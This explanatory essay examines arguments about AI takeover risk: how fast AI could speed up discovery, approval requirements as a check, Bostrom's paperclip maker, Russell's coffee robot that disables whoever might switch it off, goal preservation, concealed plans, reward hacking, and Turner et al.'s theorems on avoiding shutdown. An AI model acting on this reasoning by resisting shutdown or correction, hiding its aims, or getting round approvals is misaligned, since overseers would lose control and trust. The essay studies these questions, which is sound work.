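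Extra laboratories can make up for a lack of intelligence by running many tests at once, and people currently own the laboratories. In the example where 5% of hypotheses are productive, one regular researcher has a 14.5% chance of a productive test. If twenty such researchers choose independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%, slightly better than the superintelligent agent's 90.5% with a single laboratory. Extra laboratories help much less when each test depends on the result of the one before. Luuk adds that running many experiments in parallel takes money and permission, so an AI would need access before it could use this method.

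### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse consider most of these obstacles and still expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the research effort AI systems can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Once AI research effort is comparable to human research effort, the total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

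MacAskill and Moorhouse then calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. Researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so making progress ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times as much effort. New ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so effort has to keep growing by 40% a year to maintain that pace. Over ten years, this growth multiplies the effort by another 29, so the total increase is a little over 600-fold (21.5 × 29). MacAskill and Moorhouse conservatively forecast that effort will grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Even when they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, their forecast is a thousand times larger.

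They account for equipment with a formula in which extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of laboratories. With the same laboratories, ten times as much thinking counts as about five times as much research effort, and each further tenfold increase multiplies the effort by about five again, without limit. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a formula with a limit. Suppose a project has two steps that each take a year. If a machine makes one of them instantaneous, the project still takes a year, so it is only twice as fast.

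Jones applies this reasoning to a whole field. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and making them infinitely good at the tasks they already do speeds up progress only 2.25 times. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, the limit would rise to 4 times, and if it took over 90% of them, to 225 times. Once AI is very good at its current tasks, taking over new ones speeds up progress far more than further improvement does.

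Jones cites estimates from hundreds of research fields that support bottlenecks about this strong, but they measure how members of human teams limit each other, which may not carry over to machines. His other evidence is more persuasive. A computer now does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced nearly that fast. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, that additional researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then speeds up progress only slightly more than tenfold, and they admit that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

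They also argue that slow fields needn't hold back the average rate of progress, because mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on thinking could make up for them. That may be right about progress in general, but the average is a poor measure of danger. New theorems could raise it without producing a weapon, and a single dangerous technology might be enough to threaten humanity even if most of science stood still.

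Amodei's view falls between the two sides. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, rules and habits in human society, and the laws of physics. He still guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. He reasons that perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. He adds that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. But he is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years into one, because researchers have to repeat some experiments and can't learn everything by logic.

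Luuk's superintelligent agent is 8.9 times as fast as the regular one in the physical setting, and the other forecasts are also of a roughly tenfold acceleration. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because Luuk's figure depends on the values he chose for b. The forecasters seem to disagree less about the speed of discovery than about whether a tenfold acceleration is dangerous. Luuk calls it "an explosion in slow motion". MacAskill and Moorhouse note that at ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A tenfold acceleration wouldn't give an AI a decisive new weapon within a week of becoming superintelligent, but governments would have only one year to deal with developments that would otherwise be spread over ten.

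Some delays also depend on the researcher's goals. Amodei's list includes legal requirements for clinical trials, which a well-behaved AI would respect. An AI that wanted to hurt people would have no reason to wait for a safety trial, but it would still have to find out whether its invention worked.

### A proof in 88 hours

Luuk exempts purely digital fields from much of his argument, because tests there can run as fast as computers allow. Mathematics is the clearest case. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for roughly 90 years nobody could show whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof that it can, produced by one of the company's internal AI systems.

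International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 AI agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the problem. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. When OpenAI announced the result, no one outside the company had verified it, and the institute offering the $1 million prize had not accepted it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) still treated the problem as solved, but noted the controversy. Two weeks later, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but were finding it very hard to learn anything from it.

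The result is strong evidence that AI can make important discoveries quickly where tests are easy to run. It is harder to tell how much of the speed came from intelligence, because 10,000 agents are a very large research team. Human mathematicians were also close to a solution, and one of them told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next of the famous prize problems to be solved. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that two researchers had solved a related problem. Dividing 90 years by 88 hours therefore doesn't measure how much AI sped up the discovery.

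The proof also hasn't given anyone much power so far. A mathematician who works on the equations told NPR that understanding them better could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft wings. But engineers would still have to build something with that understanding, and Luuk makes the same point about theorems in general. If the problem had been in biology, the 10,000 agents might have spent all 88 hours waiting for one cell culture to grow. Amodei says such steps can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and human trials often take years. The mRNA COVID vaccines, which he cites as unusually fast, took nine months to reach approval.

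Other digital work leads to power more directly. Luuk mentions breaking into networks and manipulating financial systems, where a successful test may itself be the attack. AI research is also mostly digital, so AI systems might improve their successors without waiting for laboratory experiments. But it is slower than checking a proof, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AI researchers often wait days for an experiment to finish.

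### Waiting for permission

Where tests are quick, Luuk recommends slowing down the step from knowledge to access by requiring sensitive actions to have approval from more than one person, or a physical key that software can't turn. In his digital scenario, authorisations make the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long and the regular agent 1.6 times as long, so he concludes that they slow down superintelligent agents disproportionately.

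This is true only as a proportion. The authorisations add 41 units of time to the superintelligent agent's total and 56 to the regular agent's, and the superintelligent agent still finishes almost three times sooner. Its total rises by a larger factor because it was wasting so little time without them.

The simulated agents also always wait for permission, whereas a real one might look for a way around it. Luuk considers the objection that every complex system has some flaw that a superintelligence would find. He accepts that, if this is true, restricting access is futile and safety depends entirely on the AI's goals. But he replies that the agent would have to find the flaw, have the means to exploit it and act before anyone responded, all of which depends on the particular system. His reply is reasonable, but it means we can't use his simulation to estimate how often an authorisation requirement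 would hold.

In Luuk's own simulation, limiting an AI's intelligence looks more effective than limiting its access, the policy he recommends. Replacing the superintelligent agent with the regular one delays the digital project from 10.5 units to 90.3, while adding authorisations delays it only to 51.5. The difference is even greater in the physical setting. Luuk objects that nobody could reduce a system's intelligence in the middle of a fast takeover, and that if one developer held back, another would build the more intelligent system anyway. The first objection doesn't apply to a decision not to build the system, so his case against limiting intelligence depends largely on the second, which is about competition, a factor the model leaves out. Luuk admits that competition also works against authorisations. In his digital scenario, a company that dropped them would get its results about five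 times sooner.

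## The paperclip maker: how a harmless goal could lead an AI to seek power

Approval requirements matter only if an AI might want to do something that people would not approve. Several well-known scientists think a superintelligence would have no reason to want power over people. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador write that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world.

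LeCun and Zador argue that people tend to associate intelligence with the desire to dominate because humans evolved from often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals to dominate others and to reproduce. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal to win fights but don't make it want to fight. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males, presumably just as intelligent, fight each other over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. AI systems didn't evolve by natural selection, so they had no need to develop even an instinct to survive.

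The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody worries that they will swoop down and seize our cattle. He thinks a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that happily barbecue themselves for people to eat. *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* (Shermer, 2017) quotes an earlier statement in which Pinker accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

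Bostrom agrees with much of this and warns against expecting human drives in a machine. He uses an example from Yudkowsky. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress, although an alien resembling a giant insect would have no reason to find women attractive. According to Bostrom, an AI need not care about food, rivals or its reputation, and its only goal might be to count the grains of sand on an island. But unlike LeCun, Zador and Pinker, he thinks such an AI could still be dangerous.

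### The robot that fetches coffee

Stuart Russell briefly explained the reason in an online discussion of LeCun and Zador's article. In his example, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. Somebody nearby might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch that person off first. However small the risk, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, even though its designers gave it no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct.

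Suppose there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. Pressing the button raises the robot's chance of delivering the coffee from 99% to 100%, and since the robot cares about nothing else, it presses the button. But the gain is worth only a hundredth of a cup of coffee, so the robot would not press it if it cared about the person even slightly more than that. The example is good evidence that indifference can be as dangerous as hatred, but it doesn't show whether anyone would build such an indifferent robot.

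LeCun thought nobody would build a very powerful machine without safeguards in its objective, which he compared to building a car without brakes. He said designers could add new safeguards when problems appeared. Russell replied that Facebook had done something similar when it built a system to maximise clicks and had to change the objective later. LeCun saw this as an ordinary case of a company noticing a problem and fixing it. But Facebook's system could not stop the company from changing it, and Russell is worried about systems that could. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, he had already mocked people who say we can just switch such machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility".

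### Five goals that help with most others

The coffee robot has a reason to protect itself. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued more generally that all advanced AI systems would probably have several "basic drives". Bostrom quotes his definition of these drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that a machine might struggle to resist. In Bostrom's view, the machine would simply have worked out what helps it achieve its goal. He describes five such instrumental goals, each with exceptions.

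An AI whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. That gives it a reason to survive even if it places no value on its own life. The reason disappears once the goal is complete, as LeCun pointed out about the coffee robot. Software can copy itself, so an AI might let people delete one copy if others could keep pursuing the goal.

The AI also has a reason to keep its goal. If it wants paperclips and people reprogram it to want staples, it will make fewer paperclips. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal matters more than the survival of any particular copy. But an AI might change its goal to win others' trust. For instance, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let its trading partners check the change.

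Greater intelligence generally leads to better decisions, but it takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much intelligence of its own. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Better technology lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. But whether a particular technology is worth having depends on the agent's goals and on what the agent must give up to get it. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms, for example, had good reasons, because the looms threatened to make their skills obsolete.

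Finally, an agent with advanced technology can use matter and energy for almost anything. Even an AI that cared only about what happened on one planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences around it. But Bostrom says that agents that can't easily obtain or use extra resources may not seek them, and that an agent with equally powerful rivals may find that those rivals have already taken everything.

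None of these five goals is to gain power over people. But people own most of the resources on Earth and can switch off or retrain AI systems, so they might get in the way of an AI pursuing any of the five.

### From paperclips to power over people

Bostrom has used the paperclip maker since 2003 to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead an AI to seek power. In the version in *Superintelligence*, an AI that manages a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth and then much of the observable universe into paperclips. The goal is not hostile, so any danger has to come from how the AI pursues it. The table sets out the reasoning and what each step assumes.

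| The AI's reasoning | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| More paperclips are always better | The goal has no upper limit and no end date |
| Nothing else matters as much | The AI has no competing values, or gives them too little weight |
| If people switch the AI off or change its goal, there will be fewer paperclips | The AI plans ahead and understands its own situation |
| More metal, energy and machines would mean more paperclips | The AI can turn extra resources into paperclips |
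| People would object to losing these things | The AI's plans conflict with what people want |
| Power over people is the best way to deal with their objections | No cheaper route, such as trade or persuasion, would work as well |
| The AI should act now | Acting now has better prospects than waiting or cooperating |

The AI's reason to seek power depends largely on its goal being unlimited. Suppose it expects to make 10 billion paperclips if it keeps cooperating with people, and 100 billion billion if it takes over the planet. If it cares only about the average number it can expect, a one-in-a-billion chance of a successful takeover is worth 100 billion paperclips, ten times as many as cooperating, even if failure would leave it with none. Now suppose its goal is just to fill an order for 10 billion paperclips. If cooperating would fill the order 99.9% of the time, a takeover would have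 to be even more reliable to be worth trying.

An AI with an unlimited goal wouldn't necessarily gamble on one-in-a-billion odds, because it might get much better odds by waiting. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It cooperates with people until it expects to calculate more digits by destroying them, and then its behaviour changes immediately. Years of helpful behaviour would therefore be weak evidence about such a system's goal.

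Bostrom thinks even a limited goal could cause trouble. An AI that has made the 32 paperclips it wanted can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification, so it could keep using more resources to check. But as he acknowledges, the AI would keep checking only if doing so had no relevant downside and there was nothing else it preferred to do. A slight preference for saving electricity would eventually stop it. So the argument is much weaker for limited goals than for unlimited ones.

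It is also easy to overlook the assumption that the AI has no simpler way to reach its goal than seizing power. A factory that needs steel normally buys it, which is much easier than conquering a steelworks. Power over people becomes attractive if the AI wants more than people are willing to sell, or if it expects them to shut it down.

The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar point about resources in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). Today's factories make paperclips from certain metals, so timber would be useless to the AI until it had invented a way to use wood. To use every resource, the AI would first have to do a lot of research, and any physical experiments would slow it down.

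### Why wanting money doesn't lead most people to rob banks

The paperclip maker cares only about paperclips because Bostrom imagined it that way. Thorstad asks what follows for agents in general. In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom claims that power would help with many goals and, in the same sentence, uses the word "implying" to conclude that many agents would pursue it.

Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, however useful the money would be, shows that an agent with several goals won't necessarily do what would help with one of them. An agent can also pursue power without pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, so he does pursue money. Far fewer people would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people expect to fail, but also because they find ruling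 the world rather unappealing.

Defenders of the argument usually answer that AI systems will be misaligned and so won't have these scruples. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment isn't enough. An AI that valued green tea a little too highly would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. He describes two kinds that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI gives far too little weight to people losing control of their future. In "rapid swamping", the AI values some other goal so much that achieving enough of it outweighs that loss.

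Swamping makes the safeguards that LeCun proposed harder to design than brakes. Suppose engineers teach the paperclip maker that disempowering humanity would be as bad as losing a trillion paperclips. It won't take over to make an extra billion paperclips, but it will to make an extra two trillion. Raising the penalty only raises the number of extra paperclips needed to outweigh it, because each new paperclip is worth as much to the AI as the last one. People's desire for money mostly doesn't work like this, since a second million makes less difference to someone's life than the first. Engineers would have to make the protection absolute, or make each extra paperclip matter less than the last.

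Machines have sometimes learned goals that nobody intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that larger systems may also end up with slightly wrong goals, and that people may fail to notice. But he points out that many of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none shows misalignment close to what a catastrophe would require.

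That is a reasonable objection to treating a bucket as evidence of a future takeover, but it gives us little reason to expect the errors to stay small. These failures were harmless partly because a simple agent in a virtual garden couldn't have done much harm whatever its goal was.

### The AI that cures cancer by causing it

Thorstad quotes Russell's best-known example of a goal that goes wrong, from the 2019 book *Human Compatible*. People ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours it has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of compounds to test. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everybody, since that is the fastest way to find a cure.

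Pinker calls stories like this self-refuting. He says they assume that people could be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it, and that the AI could work out how to rewire brains but misunderstand a simple request. In Popular Science, he argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, not extras that engineers might forget to install.

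Thorstad makes a similar argument but offers some evidence. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he describes as far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours, it refused and said that its goal would be to save lives and reduce suffering. Russell's story is easy to believe if programmers have to write an AI's goal as a simple formula, but harder to believe if they can explain what they want in ordinary language and the AI understands the many things they leave unsaid.

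The usual reply is that understanding a value is different from having it. A con artist may understand what a lonely widow hopes for and use that knowledge to empty her bank account. Bostrom draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without some desire. On this view, a superintelligence could know everything about human morality and have no wish to follow it. The paperclip maker would understand the factory's owner well enough to know that its plans would horrify her, and would therefore have a reason to hide them.

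This is a strong reply to Pinker, who treats the disaster as a misunderstanding. It also limits what we can learn from GPT-4o's answer, because a kind system and a deceptive one would both refuse. Thorstad himself points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to help itself by saying so. We have no particular reason to suspect GPT-4o of a secret plan, but a similar answer from a much more capable system wouldn't prove that it was safe.

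The rejoinder doesn't fully defend Russell's story either. The superintelligence in the story causes a disaster by following a badly worded request too literally. If developers can train an AI to do what people mean, careless wording becomes much less dangerous. The training could still fail, because people have to reward behaviour that looks good to them, and an AI might learn to make its behaviour merely look good, as the agent with the bucket did. Whether systems that understand what people want also act on it is an empirical question, and their behaviour in experiments is better evidence than what they say about imaginary cases.

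### Would a superintelligence question its goal?

Even if training gave an AI a terrible goal, the AI might later reconsider it. Müller and Cannon raise this possibility with an AI that wants to win at the board game Go. Writers on AI risk readily imagine this AI working out that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but not that killing everybody would be bad. Müller and Cannon think this distinction is arbitrary. They ask why an AI that can think about everything relevant to winning would never question whether winning was worth so much.

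The mathematician Olle Häggström replies to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. He considers four possibilities they list: the AI can't reflect on its goal, it can but doesn't, it reflects but never changes the goal, or it changes the goal but doesn't act on the new one. He rejects the first because a superintelligence could do any kind of thinking that people can, and the last because an AI's goal is by definition what it acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect.

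His main argument is that an AI that reflected on its goal would rarely change it. To decide whether protecting ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, the AI needs a standard for comparing them. While it is deciding, its only standard is the number of paperclips. It therefore chooses the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which is usually the one it already has.

Häggström gives an exception in which a more powerful AI kidnaps the paperclip maker and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain of 100 million billion paperclips. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

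He answers the question about Go similarly. The AI can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "likely to reduce the number of games it wins", killing everyone may not be bad. If it means "against the Ten Commandments", the AI can see that killing everyone would be bad, but has no reason to care.

Häggström admits that this defence is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal by which it judges everything else. The assumption would fail if some moral facts were objective, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them made an agent act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but doesn't rule them out. Even if they were all true, people might not be safe. If pleasure were the only thing that objectively mattered, the AI might replace humans with something that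 felt more pleasure per kilogram.

His reply also has a more practical weakness. He thinks people change their goals partly because they don't know clearly what their goals are, whereas the paperclip maker knows exactly. But a language model acquires whatever goals it has through training, rather than from a formula someone wrote, so they may be as vague and inconsistent as a person's. Müller and Cannon's idea that reflection could change an AI's goals is much more plausible for a language model than for the paperclip maker.

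### What does it mean for power to help?

So far, both sides have mostly accepted that extra resources help with almost any goal. Sharadin disputes this in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. An action seems to help with a goal if it makes success more likely, but Sharadin asks what that likelihood should be compared with.

Comparing the action with doing nothing doesn't always work. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it as long as he doesn't contact anyone. Doing nothing is then exactly what helps him, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin therefore thinks we should always compare two specific actions. Doing A rather than B helps with a goal G if:

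Pr(G | A) > Pr(G | B)

This means that G is more likely if the agent does A than if it does B. Leaving out B can make harmless facts sound alarming. For example, whatever Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. Concluding that Brett has a reason to eat people would be misleading, because he will almost certainly never have to choose between the two.

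Sharadin thinks the argument about AI makes the same mistake. For almost any goal, having an extreme amount of resources is better than having none. But this would make an AI dangerous only if it had no other options, and people could then protect themselves by giving every AI a basic income. The argument depends on the stronger claim that an extreme amount is better than a moderate amount, which is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

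A defender of Bostrom could quibble that the million dollars would help if the price had gone up. This resembles the case of the AI that keeps counting its 32 paperclips. But the trouble of getting a million dollars would easily outweigh such a small advantage. Sharadin expects most such reasons to be extremely weak, and he is right about limited goals.

For goals without a limit, such as making paperclips or calculating pi, a moderate amount of resources is never enough. One of Sharadin's two answers is that nobody has shown that most possible goals are unlimited. This counts against Bostrom's claim about "almost any" goal, but it is less reassuring about the systems people will actually build. Companies don't choose goals at random, and a goal such as "increase our profits" has no natural stopping point.

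His other answer is that having resources is different from trying to get them. Sharadin would happily own many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. Pursuing an extreme amount is harder than pursuing a moderate amount, and failure could be much worse. An AI that people could easily catch and switch off therefore has a good reason to seek only a moderate amount. But that reason gets weaker as the AI gets better at acquiring resources without being stopped. So an AI's motive for seeking power depends partly on its ability, and this answer is less reassuring to someone who expects AI systems to be very capable.

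### A paperclip maker with a control problem of its own

Gans accepts almost everything that the pessimists say about the paperclip maker and still argues that it might never become powerful. His model is a "jungle" economy, in which stronger agents can take whatever they like from weaker ones. People are ranked by strength from 0 to 1, and those with strength s own f(s) of the resources. If becoming as strong as y costs the AI c(y), it ends up with:

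∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y)

This is everything owned by people weaker than y, minus what the AI used to become that strong. Becoming slightly stronger is worthwhile when f(y) is greater than c′(y), meaning that the next people own more than the AI would use to overpower them. If this is true at every level of strength, the AI takes everything. If overpowering strong people would use more resources than it gains, the AI may leave them alone, even though its goal has no limit.

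Gans then adds two assumptions. An AI can improve itself only by switching on other AI systems with specialised goals, and to gain power it needs one that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip maker starts out with no power, so this specialist would soon be stronger than its creator. The specialist would also have a different goal, and could take the paperclip maker's resources to pursue it, leaving the paperclip maker unable to make any paperclips. The paperclip maker therefore has the same problem with the specialist that people have with the paperclip maker, so it decides not to switch the specialist on. It would still use research specialists, because they couldn't seize anything. In the model, the paperclip maker has to trade for everything it needs, so its existence can't make people worse off.

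One objection is that a superintelligence might be better than people at giving another system the right goal. It could tell the specialist to gather enough power, hand over the resources and stop. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain it had enough, so it might keep going. The other AI kept counting its 32 paperclips for the same reason, and the argument has the same weakness here, because a specialist that stopped when it was nearly certain wouldn't cause the problem.

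The more serious objection is that an AI might improve itself without creating a separate agent. Gans says his paper can't settle whether that is possible, and if it is, his result no longer holds. The paperclip maker also seems to have easier ways around his assumptions. It could rent more computers and run copies of itself, which would want paperclips too and so would have no reason to rob it. It could also break into a bank's network with ordinary hacking software, which has no goals of its own. Gans's result also doesn't protect anyone from people who deliberately build an AI to gain power for themselves.

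The model is more convincing for an AI that could become more intelligent only by training a new system from scratch. Two of Bostrom's instrumental goals would conflict, because the AI would want a more intelligent successor but would also want to be sure it cared about paperclips. The AI might have to delay building one until it had worked out how to control what a trained system wants, a problem its own makers had failed to solve.

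## The shutdown choice: what the theorems on power-seeking prove

People chose the goals of the coffee robot and the paperclip maker to make a point, so a sceptic can always answer with a different goal. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this objection by asking which actions would be best under most of the goals an agent could have, and they proved theorems about the answer. They wanted to clarify the dispute between people like Bostrom and Russell, who expect intelligent machines to seek power, and people like LeCun and Pinker, who think this treats machines as if they were human.

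A very small decision is enough to explain the theorems. An agent is in a corridor with two exits. One leads to permanent shutdown. The other leads into a room with three places to stand, A, B and C. The agent arrives at A, and from then on it can stay put or move to either of the other places, but it can never return to the corridor. (The example in the paper has a second room and a few more complications.)

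The agent's goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number. At every step the agent collects the number for the state it is in. Its patience depends on a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, because a reward that comes one step later is worth only γ times as much. An optimal policy is a plan that gives the agent the greatest total after discounting, and Turner and colleagues treat a highly intelligent agent as one that follows such a plan.

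### A measure of power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols, the power of an agent in state s is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent has no control over it. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

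Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. In the room, it can settle in whichever of three states has the highest reward, which is 3/4 on average. So the agent has more power in the room, even though some reward functions would make it better off in shutdown.

The definition assumes that the agent knows how to use every option it has. By that standard, anyone who can buy a lottery ticket has the power to win the lottery, since one of the tickets will win. An appendix to the paper therefore measures power by what the agent knows how to do. In one example there are five final states, but the agent can reach two of them only by finding the right action among an astronomically large number. With the same random rewards as before, an agent that acts blindly has a power of 1/2.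 One that has learned to reach the three easy states has 3/4, and one that can reach all five has 5/6. The agent gains power by learning, even though its surroundings stay the same. But an agent with only one state open to it couldn't gain any power this way, so intelligence and access both matter in the model.

### What "most" means

No theorem could show that every agent avoids shutdown, because a reward function might assign a reward of 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else. Turner and colleagues therefore make claims about "most" reward functions, using "most" in an unusual sense.

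Take any reward function and list every way of handing out the same rewards to different states. They call this list the function's orbit. Each version on the list then votes on a claim, such as that the agent has more power in the room than in shutdown. The claim holds for most reward functions if, whichever function we started with, at least as many versions vote for it as against it. In symbols, f₁ ≥most f₂ means that for every D:

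|{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)}| ≥ |{D′ in the orbit of D : f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)}|

D can be a single reward function or a set of beliefs about which reward function the agent has. A tie counts as "most", so the word can mean as little as half.

One of the two main results is that states with more options have more power. If we can relabel the futures open to an agent in state s′ so that they all appear among the futures open to it in s, then:

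POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

The other result is about what the agent does. It concerns a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its average reward in the long run. Suppose such an agent could end up in a larger set of long-run outcomes, L, or a smaller set, S. If L contains a relabelled copy of S, and neither set shares any states with the agent's remaining worthwhile outcomes, then:

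P(L) ≥most P(S)

P(L) is the probability that an outcome in L is the best one available. In the proof, whenever a reward function makes shutdown best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and A makes the room best instead. Each reward function that favors shutdown is therefore paired with one that favors the room, so shutdown can't be best under more reward functions than the room. The reward functions that make B or C best also favor the room and aren't in any of these pairs, so the room is best under more reward functions than shutdown.

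It follows that patient agents usually don't settle in any one state. A robot, for example, probably won't stay for ever in the exact centre of a room, though it might pass through. But an agent can't leave shutdown once it enters, so in most cases it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If going left gets the player killed by a ghost, while going right leaves thousands of long-run outcomes open, most reward functions favour going right, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

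### One time in four

We can calculate a probability of shutdown for the corridor, though the theorems don't give one. If the agent is patient and its rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the four final states are equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is best one time in four. If the room had 99 places instead of three, shutdown would be best one time in a hundred.

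The agent's choice depends heavily on its patience. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with A, where it enters the room, and would choose shutdown half the time. The number of options in the room also doesn't measure how strongly the agent prefers it to shutdown. An agent that gets 0.90 from shutdown and 0.91 from the room will choose the room, but it wouldn't give up much to get there.

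An agent also doesn't always go where it has the most power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route keeps three final states open, while another leads more directly to two of them. The first route gives the agent more power (3/4 compared with 2/3), but the second is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because it is the more direct way to the final state they reward most.

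The theorems cover optimal policies in settings with a finite number of states, where the agent can observe everything relevant. Real AI systems often can't observe that much, and training rarely makes their policies optimal. Turner and colleagues still expect their main conclusions to generalise, and conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and that they don't yet formally understand when seeking it would take power away from anyone else.

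### Dreamland

Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room still has three, a patient agent with independent random rewards has fifteen places to settle. The best one is in Dreamland 12/15, or 80%, of the time.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would choose Dreamland, the danger is easy to avoid, because engineers who can't get an AI to accept shutdown could send it to Dreamland instead. If they wouldn't, the likely reason is that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them about equally. But such an agent would no longer be choosing as the count predicts.

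The arithmetic supports him. If all twelve dreams share a single reward, the best state is in Dreamland only one time in four, as often as it is shutdown. The agent can still do everything it could before. The probability falls from 80% to 25% only because fewer of the differences between states matter to the agent.

A defender could accept this and say that options in the real world, unlike those in Dreamland, differ in important ways, because an AI that keeps running could help bring about very different futures. That is plausible, but we can't tell which differences matter without knowing something about the AI's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge.

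The easy solution might not work either. In the model, nobody can switch Dreamland off, but a real Dreamland would run on computers that people could unplug, and an agent that liked it there would have a reason to stop them.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad also objects that the theorems are about the wrong claim. The argument for catastrophe depends on agents pursuing power so far that humanity permanently loses control. Avoiding shutdown helps explain why people couldn't stop an agent that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the agent would try.

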